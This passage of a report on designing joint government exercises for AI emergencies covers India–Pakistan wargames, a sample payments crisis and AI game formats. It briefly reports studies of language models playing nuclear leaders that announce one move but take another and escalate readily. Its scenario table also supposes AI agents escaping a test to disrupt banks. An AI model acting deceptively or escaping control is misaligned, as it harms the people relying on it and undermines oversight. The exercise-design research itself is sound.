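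The notice should give the dates, the offices involved and a phone number, but it can leave out the scenario. An attacker could announce an exercise as cover, so a notice wouldn't prove peaceful intentions. But it would give a worried duty officer someone to call, and sending notices would give the planned US–China incident channel some routine use.

### Indians and Pakistanis in the same game

The US Naval War College came close to joint play in January 1999, eight months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Taylor (2001), in *India and Pakistan*, describes the college's two-day game, in which people from 15 countries represented their own governments at the UN Security Council. He calls this unusual because Americans normally played every role in games sponsored by the US government.

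The Indian and Pakistani players could choose their own diplomatic moves, but the organisers had scripted most of the military ones. In the script, Pakistan ordered a nuclear attack on advancing Indian troops. The Indian player then announced that India had launched 12 nuclear weapons in return.

In the discussion afterwards, the senior Pakistani player said that without the script, Pakistan would have asked for a ceasefire in the first move. The Indian player said India would have worked hard for peace, but that only one response to a Pakistani nuclear strike was acceptable. Both had an interest in making their country sound reasonable. But the Pakistani player had challenged the step that the whole American scenario depended on, and an all-American group of players might never have questioned it.

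#### The Naval Postgraduate School's workshops

Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, had become an American citizen and a lecturer at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. He had found that seminars could take a whole day to produce one or two important points, as he explained in the school's *NPS Academics Quietly Contribute to International Diplomacy Efforts*. He replaced them with simulations, in which he wanted the players to make their own moves. A US Defense Department agency paid for the school's unofficial talks.

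The first workshop took place in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in March 2013. According to a description of the published report, *South Asian Stability Workshop*, former officers, civilians and academics came from India, Pakistan and the United States. The Indians and Pakistanis formed national teams and played three moves of a crisis set in 2018. A second exercise followed in Kuala Lumpur in February 2015. *South Asian Stability Workshop 2.0* (Khan, Wueger and colleagues, 2016) says the exercise explored how a crisis could spread by accident or misjudgement at sea, in the air and on land, and how the two sides might calm it. The planners also hoped to "bridge strategic communication gaps", according to the Center on Contemporary Conflict's *South Asia Crisis Simulation Exercise 2.0* (2014).

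Khan described putting the players into a "perfect-storm situation", partly of their own making, and watching for 72 hours to see whether they could find a way out. Unlike a two-hour tabletop, that gives players time to live with the results of a bad decision.

#### What one Indian player learned

Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, an Indian defence analyst, took part in a series of India–Pakistan war games whose latest round was in Dubai in 2015. He does not name the organiser. In *An India-Pakistan nuclear war (in a war game)*, he wrote that the Indian players had been sure they understood how the enemy thought and were shocked to find they were wrong. The Pakistani side reacted much more fiercely to Indian blockades, air strikes and ground attacks than the Indians had expected.

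In one game, an Indian air strike seemed to have set off a Pakistani nuclear warhead. Surprisingly, the Pakistani players chose to ignore the explosion and did not use nuclear weapons first, despite grave provocation. Iyer-Mitra worried that this apparently good news could encourage Indians to be more aggressive, and he asked whether any Indian leader would risk a million lives on the results of a wargame.

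This is a serious problem for the idea that joint play creates shared expectations, because a player may come home with a vivid but false expectation and hold it more firmly for having seen it played out. The games nearly always ended in war, and Iyer-Mitra thought this was partly because they left out the cautious bureaucrats, business leaders and regional politicians who might restrain a real Indian government. He also found the games surprisingly useful for gathering intelligence, which supports concerns about spying.

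### Two games in Bahrain

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, ran two simulations with Indian and Pakistani participants in Bahrain in February 2026. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually full account of them, including the moves in each round and what the teams said in private.

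The crisis involved two invented states, Yellow (which resembled India) and Purple (which resembled Pakistan). A bomb had killed civilians in Yellow's capital, and Yellow had already struck what it called a terrorist camp in Purple. Each team had a leader, ministers, diplomats and a senior officer with a hotline to the other side. Each team could take up to six actions in each of the four rounds, and the organisers decided the results. The players didn't know which round would be the last, so they couldn't save a reckless move for it. The organisers ruled out accidents and rescue by outside powers.

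In one game, the Indians played Yellow and the Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow called to say its strike was not meant to harm the Purple state. Purple replied that it would restore its sovereignty "come what may". It then refused a call from Blue, which represented the United States, and attacked Yellow's bases. By the last round Purple had stopped answering Yellow's calls, and the game ended without a ceasefire.

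In the other game the teams swapped countries. The officers spoke on the hotline in every round, yet the fighting escalated faster. Each side bombed the other's oil refineries, and Purple moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. But the calls gradually produced a deal. Purple proposed a ceasefire and a joint investigation of the original bombing. In the next round Yellow accepted the investigation, and Purple suggested that both sides announce a ceasefire at the same time. They agreed to one in the final round, though Yellow's defence minister admitted afterwards that the team had thought it was a bluff.

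Wheeler and colleagues attribute the ceasefire partly to players worrying less about the enemy and more about losing control of events as nuclear war came closer. The players' remarks suggest another explanation, which the report also gives: both teams thought they had done enough damage to claim victory at home. We can't tell from two games which mattered more, especially since the teams had also swapped roles.

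The hotline results are a warning for anyone designing an incident channel. Both teams wanted to hit back before offering peace to avoid looking weak, so the offer reached an opponent who had just been attacked. One officer said that talking and then striking felt "like a betrayal". More calls would not have fixed this without some prior understanding that a call to stop the fighting would come with a pause in it.

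The day after each game, the players discussed their choices and then worked in mixed groups on what might have helped. They suggested a hotline between national security advisers, more use of existing lines in peacetime, a shared dictionary of strategic terms, and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Participants in BASIC's earlier dialogues had already made some of these proposals, so it is hard to say how much the games added. The players do seem to have learned how quickly moves that felt restrained could add up to an escalation that one of them called "scary in many ways".

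### What a stand-in can't supply

The role swap in Bahrain was also a test of one-sided games. The organisers had hoped that playing the other country would make the players more sympathetic to it, but the players based their roles on what they already believed about the enemy. A Pakistani playing one of Yellow's ministers saw a chance "once and for all to establish dominance over Purple". The remark shows how this player expected Indian ministers to talk, whether or not they actually talk that way.

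American officials who play China in an AI exercise are likely to act on American assumptions about China. If they conclude that China would hide a runaway AI system, that is mostly evidence of what Americans expect China to do.

Playing against a real opponent can help players correct mistakes about each other's intentions. In the role-swap game, Yellow's team was short of time and decided to show resolve by bombing an airbase that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Purple's defence minister thought the strike was meant to weaken Purple's nuclear forces. Observers in both rooms let the organisers compare what Yellow intended with what Purple understood, and the players could discuss the difference the next day. An AI exercise could expose a similar misunderstanding if one government cut off a foreign company's cloud access to contain a fault and the other government saw this as the start of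 economic warfare.

For this to work, the players have to represent their own side, explain themselves honestly afterwards and know how their government thinks. Retired officers can do much of this, but they can't say what a new leader will do. Analysts outside government may know even less, but they also take part in simulations. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, included an India–Pakistan simulation in a September 2019 workshop for more than 25 analysts from five countries.

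When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, they agreed a ceasefire on 10 May over the hotline between their directors-general of military operations, after diplomacy that included the United States, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). The hotline was set up after their 1971 war, four decades before the Colombo workshop. Veterans of the simulations may have given advice privately, but no public evidence shows that a contact or lesson from a joint game helped end the fighting.

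## Writing a scenario for an AI emergency

A scenario should bring players to a hard decision and then let them make it. The Naval War College's 1999 game scripted Pakistan's nuclear attack, so the players did not get to make the biggest decision. In an AI scenario, it is tempting to spend most of the effort on the technology and too little on the players' decisions.

### From the decision to the cleared text

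Scenario writers should begin with the decision they want to force players to make. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Training Course* (TRTR, 2024), a set of slides on the US government's exercise method, puts objectives first and bases the scenario on them. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, says the decision shouldn't be obvious or binary. "Would you stop the attack?" is a useless question, but "Would you stop it by switching off a model that your hospitals use?" is better, especially if players can also switch the model off for an hour or in one region, or ask an ally to go first.

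Next comes an incident that makes the decision urgent. If nothing gets worse while the players wait, most officials will sensibly wait.

The third step is to decide what players know and when they learn it. The organisers need a single account of what is really happening, which exercise staff call the ground truth. The State of Oregon's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template for US exercises, has a page for it so that everyone running the exercise works from the same story. Players get only part of this account. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame for NATO defence attachés, the organisers deliberately gave everyone incomplete information, including the AI system that played Russia.

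In a joint exercise, each delegation should be missing different information. If one has the bank records and another has the AI company's warning, they have a reason to call each other. If every delegation gets the same bulletin, the exercise can't test whether they would have shared it. Zacharis and colleagues recommend a master list of injects with the time, recipient and channel for each, and warn that too many injects can paralyse the players.

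The writers then decide who has leverage over whom. Shamir and colleagues did this well in their European exercises by having criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the players' own government had publicly backed and funded. The government could act against the developer only by admitting its own mistake. For a joint exercise, the writers should list what each delegation can do alone and what it can do only with another's help, to make sure that every delegation has some way to act.

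Technical experts should then check whether an AI system could do what the draft describes, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the company could really stop it. One implausible detail gives sceptical players an excuse to dismiss the rest. Experts like to add detail, but players need only what could change a decision. How an attack works rarely affects a decision, and it doesn't belong in a text that will pass through several governments. Lawyers and press officers should read the draft too. UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre, ran a tabletop on an AI-driven crisis that combined disruption with misinformation, reputational damage and legal questions, and engineers would miss mistakes in most of these areas.

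Finally, every delegation clears the text, because an official who finds their country insulted in it may walk out, or stay without contributing anything useful. To keep some surprise, ministries can clear only the background, the cast, the rules and a list of forbidden subjects, while one official from each government who won't be playing reads the injects. Some of these readers will tip off their own side, which does less harm if the hard part of each inject is guessing what the other delegations will do.

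### Why the likeliest event is a poor choice

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing a scenario by asking experts which AI emergency is most likely. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, so any ranking is unreliable. Even the most likely emergency will probably not be the one that happens. If planners list 20 possible emergencies, and the most likely has a 15% chance of coming next, rehearsing only that one leaves an 85% chance that they have rehearsed the wrong one. British planners had this problem when they put influenza at the top of their risk register and then faced COVID-19.

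Choosing scenarios by hand also introduces bias. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 were about terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them was also skewed toward terrorism.

Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety instead. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. If several scenarios fit one combination, they choose the most severe.

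The questions vary by class. For loss of control, they ask whether the AI capability is in few hands, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun improving itself. For cyber threats, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether the capability is in few hands and whether the AI acts without a human approving the step that matters. A team planning an exercise about payments might fill the eight cyber boxes like this:

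| Intended? | In few hands? | AI acts alone? | Possible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A state sets its secret AI agents loose on another country's payment system |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same state's agents propose targets, and an officer approves each one |
| Yes | No | Yes | Criminals point agents built on an open-weight model at banks and leave them running |
| Yes | No | No | Many small gangs use a cheap model to plan thefts, which they then carry out |
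| No | Yes | Yes | A developer's unreleased agents escape from a test and disrupt real banks |
| No | Yes | No | A central bank halts payments on bad advice from a model that few institutions have |
| No | No | Yes | Widely used fraud-checking agents malfunction and block honest payments |
| No | No | No | Staff at hundreds of banks follow the same wrong advice from a popular model |

The boxes require different responses. If only a few actors have the capability, governments can pressure one company or state, but if it is widespread there may be nobody to contact. Several boxes would still look alike at first. A bank under attack would see little more than AI disrupting its payments, whether the agents belonged to a state, belonged to criminals or were faulty, so an exercise that leaves the cause open can cover all three. A government with time for only two separate exercises could choose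 contrasting scenarios, such as those in the first and last rows.

Mengesha and colleagues built the method to identify which capabilities governments need, and using it for exercises is an extension of that purpose. In their pilot, they rated government capabilities against the scenarios, asking, for example, whether each one was needed, whether anything could replace it and what harm it might do. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, one of which favours capabilities that help in the most scenarios without doing severe harm.

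Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules, but not under one that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI model already in use.

This is encouraging for joint exercises, but the evidence is thin. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the ranking tentative. Coordination was also likely to do well under most of these rules, because they favour capabilities that are useful in many emergencies, and coordination helps a little in nearly any emergency. The exception matters more for scenario writers. Players can coordinate well and still fail to contain anything, so a scenario should push them to act rather than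 let them finish with a joint statement.

### Choices that can wreck a joint exercise

#### Real or invented countries

If a scenario uses real countries, players know the laws and who has the power to act. But if a page describing the collapse of an ally's banks leaked to the press, it could cause a diplomatic row or even a bank run. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, describes a subtler problem. Designers often add a sudden crisis to today's relations between countries, but those relations contain many reasons to keep the peace, so players find the crisis hard to believe. Heath would base the politics on countries that actually went to war. Writers of an AI scenario could similarly borrow from a past banking or cyber crisis.

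Invented countries cause less offence than real ones. *Crisis Averted* (Rafiq, 2026) describes Dystopia, a region of six invented states that UNIDIR created for a conference on cyber incidents. Panels discussed the scenario but nobody played it, so it can't show how officials would behave there. In a played game, officials may waste an hour learning the map and then do things their own governments never would. A reasonable compromise is to invent the countries but give each delegation the legal powers and procedures it has at home.

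#### Blame open or settled

A delegation that the scenario blames from the start will either stay away or spend the exercise denying responsibility. It is much easier to get rivals to take part if the scenario blames terrorists. At the 2014 nuclear summit in The Hague, Barack Obama, Xi Jinping and other leaders played a game in which an unidentified group had stolen nuclear material from an unnamed country. Angela Merkel grumbled about having to play, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Obama, world leaders play interactive nuclear war game at summit*. The leaders answered questions anonymously on touch screens, the NZ Herald reported. Any of the answers could be right for some country, according to NBC News Clone's *When War Games Meets a Model UN*, a repost of an NBC News report.

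Two years later, Obama chaired a similar discussion in Washington. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Attends Scenario-Based Policy Discussion and Closing Session* (2016), Xi called terrorism the common enemy of humanity and made a four-part proposal for fighting it. So rival leaders will take part when nobody present is to blame. But Xi's reply was general policy, most of which he could have prepared without seeing the scenario. And when everybody condemns the culprit, the exercise leaves out the suspicion that would make a real AI emergency so difficult.

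Leaving open who is to blame preserves suspicion, but players may treat the game as a detective story and wait for the solution. They therefore have to face decisions before it arrives. Evidence can still be ambiguous when it appears. Investigators in Dystopia traced the attack to the territory of a state called Cosmos, which did not prove that its government was responsible.

#### Harm shared or one-sided

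A scenario works better when it harms several countries, but unevenly. If only one country suffers, the others offer sympathy and advice, and nobody finds out what they would risk. If every country suffers equally and at once, cooperation looks easier than it would be. In Dystopia, untreated waste ran into a lake that three states shared, while the blackouts spread across two.

Scenario writers should take care in choosing which state suffers most. Ursa, the less developed state in Dystopia, suffered badly and had also done nothing with an early warning about the flaw that let the attackers in. A delegation from a developing country might reasonably object to playing a state that is both badly harmed and inept.

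#### Today's AI or tomorrow's

CISA's 2024 exercise used what an official described to Axios as "threats we are seeing now". Using current threats lets officials practice procedures they already have, but may prepare them for problems that are soon out of date. RAND looks further ahead, treating each scenario in its series as both an immediate crisis and a signpost of AI progress. Players may then reject the scenario as unbelievable and spend the session arguing about AI. Organizers can help by asking players to accept one assumption about what AI can do at the start and keeping everything else familiar.

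Even a scenario about today's AI goes out of date quickly. Israel's finance ministry spent a year planning a ten-country simulation of a cyberattack on the financial system, according to Ynetnews' *Israel heads multinational simulation of major cyberattack on world markets*. That is too long for an AI scenario. The IMF's figures on software flaws suggest that attackers are getting faster, so a realistic timetable could become far too slow while the organisers were still planning. Laws change as well. Mengesha and colleagues note that an EU duty to report serious AI incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. A scenario written that spring might have left the company free not to report an incident.

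Experts can revise a draft in days, but several governments may need months to clear one. The writers should therefore keep the technical assumptions on a separate sheet, including what the AI can do, how fast it can do it, and who can switch it off. Experts could check the sheet a month before the exercise and again in the final week, and governments would review it again only if a correction changed one of the decisions in the exercise. The rest of the scenario can stay usable for longer. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) recommends reusing and adapting scenarios, and reports that AI tools were good at producing variants of injects but did not replace the designers' judgement.

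### A worked example: the payments crisis

Suppose four governments play four invented countries. Arland and Belmark are allies, and Corvia is their rival. Delmora has good relations with all three and is the only one without a frontier AI developer. AI agents are attacking payment systems, and the players have to decide whether to act together before anyone knows who or what is behind the attacks.

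Banks in all four countries use Osprey, an AI agent made by an Arland company, to check payments. Corvia's leading developer has released an open-weight model called Kestrel. The cause of the emergency may be criminals, a state or a malfunction in Osprey. The organisers choose one before the game and tell only the control team. If they choose a state, it is a fifth country that no delegation represents, so nobody has to play the culprit. Corvia's players can truthfully say that their country didn't do it, but they can't prove it.

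Each government has something the others need:

- Arland can order its company to suspend Osprey.
- Belmark hosts the clearing house for cross-border payments and can cut any country off.
- Corvia can search computers on its own territory, and its engineers know Kestrel best.
- Delmora suffers the first attacks, so it has the best records of how they began.

The four governments have already agreed that payment failures in two or more countries count as an emergency. (Researchers have proposed eight criteria for setting such thresholds.) Because of this agreement, the players don't have to argue about whether they are in a crisis, which took up officials' time in the European exercises. The agreement also means that no one has to warn anyone when the first inject arrives.

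| Game time | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | Delmora's central bank finds that AI agents are sending false payment orders and that wages have not arrived. Osprey's maker privately tells Arland that some of its agents in Delmora are behaving oddly. Belmark and Corvia hear nothing. | Delmora and Arland each decide whom to warn and how much to say, knowing that a leak could start a bank run. |
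| Monday, 11:00 | Payments are failing in all four countries. Arland's intelligence service reports that some false orders came through computers in Corvia. Corvia's investigators report that an Arland-made agent sent them. | Arland and Corvia each decide whether to accuse the other, ask for an explanation or share their evidence. Belmark decides whether to cut Corvia off from the clearing house. |
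| Monday, 17:00 | Osprey's maker offers to suspend it worldwide at 18:00 but can't promise that the attacks will stop, because some may be running on Kestrel. Delmora's banks can't process payments without Osprey and ask for emergency cash. | The four have an hour to agree whether to suspend Osprey, where and for how long, who will lend to Delmora and what to tell the public. If they fail, Arland must decide alone. |

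The appeal for cash has a precedent in Collective Strength, the Israeli-led simulation. Banks in the exercise sought emergency help in many currencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMF, 10 countries simulate cyber attack on global financial system* (2021). The players included treasury officials from ten countries, among them Israel, the United States, Germany and Thailand, but none from China or Russia. Adding a rival country to the players makes even sharing a bank's records a difficult choice.

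Each of the three injects fits all three causes. Criminals could have rented computers in Corvia, a hostile state could have used them to frame Corvia, and Osprey runs in Corvian banks anyway. If Arland and Corvia compared their reports at 11:00, they might realise that both had seen the same payment orders and that neither report proved anything. But each would also show a rival how much its investigators can see.

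The best response depends on the cause. Suspending Osprey would end a malfunction but do little about criminals using Kestrel. Cutting Corvia off might slow the criminals, but if a fifth state had framed Corvia, cutting it off would give that state the quarrel it wanted. Because the injects don't reveal the cause, the organisers can also change the cause and run the game again with new players.

Before the exercise, the organisers should try the injects on a few officials who won't be playing. If they all give the same answer within a minute, the decision is too easy. If they can't tell what they have to decide, the inject is too complicated.

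## Running the game and recording decisions

Once a scenario is ready, the organisers have to decide how much the players' choices will affect events. In RAND's AI exercises, a facilitator leads a single group through two turns written in advance. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, rival teams make moves and a facilitator uses dice to work out the results. RAND's format is shorter and easier to repeat, but Intelligence Rising gives players opponents who can surprise them, and a joint exercise needs elements of both.

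### One group and a fixed script

RAND researchers used the "Day After" format in the early 1990s to study what the United States should do if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the exercises, which had more than 200 participants, mostly officials, military officers, congressional staff and analysts from Washington.

Groups of 6 to 12 players acted as advisers to the US President. They began on "the day of" a nuclear crisis, then moved to "the day after" somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back months or years to "the day before" and discussed which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. At every step, each group wrote the President a memo recommending a decision.

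Millot and colleagues had considered a game in which one team played the United States and another played the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have gone in its own direction, making the groups hard to compare, and because the researchers would have been too busy running the games to watch the players. RAND later used the Day After method to simulate an information warfare crisis, with players from government and the telecommunications industry, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

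Smith and colleagues explain that in the two-hour AI version, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs a meeting of 10 to 16 players. An expert briefs them and answers questions. The players work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, the expert brings worse or at least unexpected news, and the group repeats these steps. The facilitator then asks what the players now think of their original answers. Only some runs include the "day before" step.

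A format this short is easy to repeat. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario about an AI-generated virus with ten groups totaling 119 people, as described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. The page lists international partners among the people the games are meant to prepare, but doesn't say whether any of them played the role of their own governments.

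The format is awkward for multinational games because all the players advise the same president. If officials from four governments played this way, a skilled facilitator might lead them to a recommendation that none of their governments would accept. Each government's officials need to play as a separate team that can refuse the other teams' proposals.

### Rival teams, secret moves and dice

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, who gave it proper rules in 2019. Its standard version has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is really a wargame. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, explain the rules. A turn represents two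 years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate. They can make promises or threats, or propose a treaty.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and describes them in its own words. A government might offer visas to AI researchers or order a cyberattack. With only two actions, it has to neglect something.
3. Each team divides its research effort among projects on a chart that shows which advances depend on which others. Safety research competes with everything else.
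4. The teams hand in their choices without seeing anyone else's. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
5. The facilitator settles all the moves together, using each team's scores for budget, military strength, influence and cyber power. If China's team tries to steal Alphabet's research, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a roll of the dice.
6. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm from new AI products, and the next turn begins.

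The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and if it isn't, the story ends badly for everybody.

Teams can also break agreements in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one team cheated.

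### What the facilitators remember of 43 games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the games. A colleague who hadn't run any games gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then separately listed what they thought the games had shown, and the three met to sort their answers into themes.

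Facilitators remembered teams often racing to develop advanced AI. Players representing companies told governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait, and no team delayed because of safety concerns. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead near the end.

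Governments often began serious negotiations only in the last part of the game, when they had too little time to find terms that satisfied both sides. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players have the best chance of a good ending when they recognise the danger early, build trust over years of game time and agree on strict checks.

This gives only limited support for regular contact between governments, partly because the rules themselves produce some of the patterns. The designers set out to model a race and made companies outrun any government that failed to act early, so it is no surprise that companies outran governments in play. The study relies on the recollections of facilitators who had helped design the game, and they wrote it with the colleague who organised those recollections. The facilitators had swapped lessons between games, so their memories aren't independent, as they acknowledge.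 The study also gives few counts, so it is hard to tell how frequently the events described as happening "often" occurred.

The choice of players is another weakness. Of the 43 games, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. Many of the players were students or trainees, and the study's list of groups has no category for governments. The facilitators report that the teams playing China were careful about safety. They say they have themselves become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protects Western countries' autonomy. Their evidence is largely how Westerners imagined China would act. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

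The finding about late bargaining is still worth testing with officials. Organisers could run the same scenario with two similar groups, letting one negotiate from the start and the other only in the last turn, and see which reaches an agreement its members would carry out.

### Umpires, loud players and interpreters

An umpire's opinions can decide the outcome of a game without anybody noticing. Intelligence Rising's facilitators sometimes handled similar moves differently, for example when a government tried to nationalise a company. Such inconsistency matters little in a student game, but if an umpire from Arland, one of the four countries in the payments crisis, rules that the police in rival Corvia found nothing, Corvia's players have good reason to distrust the ruling.

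Organisers can appoint a small panel with a member from each government and have it write down the reason for every ruling. The panel should consult the participants who know most about the question. In a scenario where Belmark cuts Corvia off from Belmark's clearing house, for example, Corvia's players can probably say which payments would stop first. When nobody knows, dice are useful, as long as the panel states the odds before rolling.

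Senior or talkative players can also discourage others from disagreeing. Once a deputy minister has said that the attack obviously came from Corvia, junior colleagues may keep their doubts to themselves. The National Security Institute guarded against this in its game for NATO attachés by having each country submit its own priorities before the group discussion. The countries then had 30 minutes to reach a majority view. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. Within a delegation, every player can take two minutes to write down an answer before anybody speaks, and the facilitator can then call on the most junior player first.

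Playing in several languages takes more time. If an interpreter waits for each speaker to finish, an hour's meeting contains only about half an hour of discussion. Simultaneous interpretation is faster, but the interpreters need to read the scenario beforehand and agree how to translate its main terms. Even an ordinary word can mislead. When Arland offers to "suspend" Osprey, the AI agent that banks use to check payments, it may mean for an hour or until further notice. A delegation listening to a translation may not realise it should ask which. Delegations should therefore put important proposals in writing.

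Bringing everyone to the same place also helps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were often more engaged and inventive in person, and that facilitators could follow events more easily.

### When an AI plays the missing government

If a rival government won't take part, organisers could have an AI model play its role. Two recent projects suggest that the model can be a lively opponent, but not necessarily a realistic one.

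Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with no human players. Each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. Payne measured how far the models escalated, how often they did what they had announced and how accurately they predicted their opponents.

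At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. American officials in Cold War games were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so these models look like poor substitutes for human leaders.

The scenario also made a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Organisers of the payments crisis should still be careful, because players have only an hour to reach their final decision, and a model playing Corvia might become aggressive at 17:50 because of the countdown rather than Corvia's goals.

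In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran a game in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage of the boarding. The NATO players disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back.

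To test whether the AI behaved plausibly, the institute had the attachés and four outside experts on Russia judge it. They recognised its mixture of pressure and deniability, but found it too calm and logical. For instance, it never made a direct nuclear threat. The designers had encouraged this caution by including a penalty for escalation in the AI's instructions. The AI also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there, and the Latvian attaché noticed that it had justified a "safety zone" by citing a shipping convention that doesn't provide for one.

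Payne's models seem too aggressive and the institute's too restrained, probably in part because of their instructions. Payne told the model in some scenarios that its opportunity might not come again. An organiser would have to test the particular model and instructions they planned to use, and could judge the results only by asking experts whether they looked right.

An AI opponent can still help organisers prepare for a joint exercise. They can use it to test injects, and it may produce moves they hadn't considered, which was Schelling's reason for wanting a second player.

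But an AI playing a country can't give the other players a contact in that country's government. The Arctic game didn't introduce the Norwegian attaché to any Russian official or give Russian officials any more reason to take a call from Oslo. Nobody in Moscow learned how NATO might respond either, so even a perfect imitation of Russia would have informed only one side. The attachés may have made useful contacts with each other, but the institute wasn't trying to measure that.

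### A half-day timetable for the payments crisis

The payments crisis exercise can use prepared news, as in RAND's format, and private, simultaneous moves, as in Intelligence Rising. Each of the four delegations has its own room with three players, a note-taker and a phone. The first turn covers the 06:00 and 11:00 injects, and the second covers the 17:00 inject.

| Real time | Game time | What happens |
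|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Before the crisis | The facilitator explains the rules and gives each delegation its own background sheet. |
| 09:20 | Monday, 06:00 | Turn 1 begins. Delmora and Arland read their messages and decide whom to call. Belmark and Corvia, which have heard nothing, write down how soon they would expect the others to warn them of a payment failure. |
| 09:55 | Monday, 11:00 | All four receive the next inject. They can call each other, and they hand in their moves by 10:30. |
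| 10:30 | Clock stopped | The players have coffee while the umpires settle the results. |
| 10:50 | Monday, 17:00 | Turn 2 begins. The umpires announce the results and deliver the last inject. |
| 11:00 | Monday, 17:00 to 18:00 | The delegations meet and have a real hour to decide what to do about Osprey, the loan to Delmora and the public statement. |
| 12:00 | Monday, 18:00 | Each delegation privately writes down who at home would have to approve its decision and what might stop them. |
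| 12:10 | After the crisis | The organisers reveal the cause. The delegations explain their choices and compare the warnings they expected with the ones they got. |
| 12:40 | The day before | Mixed groups list what they would have wanted in place before Monday. The session ends at 13:00. |

This timetable assumes simultaneous interpretation or a shared language. Otherwise the organisers should allow a full day.

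The private question at noon is a gentler version of asking teams whether they will cheat. Serving officials are unlikely to admit that they would break an agreement, but they may well say that their central bank would refuse to lend the money. If the answers show that two of the four governments couldn't have acted by 18:00, the players have found a problem that an optimistic joint statement would have hidden.

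The umpires also need a few spare injects. If Arland suspends Osprey during the first turn, for example, the message in which the company offers to suspend it would no longer make sense. The umpires could replace it with one in which Delmora's banks plead to have Osprey back and the company asks whether to restart it. The delegations would still face a hard decision about Osprey, and Arland's earlier choice would have affected the game.

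### What the note-takers write down

RAND's note-takers record the issues players struggle with, the capabilities they want and the plans they wish they had. They also note needs that the discussion only implies. Analysts then compare the notes from different runs.

In a joint exercise, the note-taker in each room should also record the reason for every decision, whom the delegation called, and what it asked for but couldn't get. An entry for Belmark might read:

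> 10:20. Belmark decided not to cut Corvia off, because the clearing house has to give a day's notice. Belmark asked Corvia's central bank for payment records. The bank said only the police could release them, and Belmark had no phone number for the police.

Belmark held back because of a notice rule, which it could change next month. If the note recorded only Belmark's restraint, Corvia might mistake this for trust.

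The notes must also separate what players chose from what the umpires did with those choices. Payne's games included random accidents that replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. The main text explains that accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out nuclear war, but some footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which would mislead anyone who read only those footnotes.

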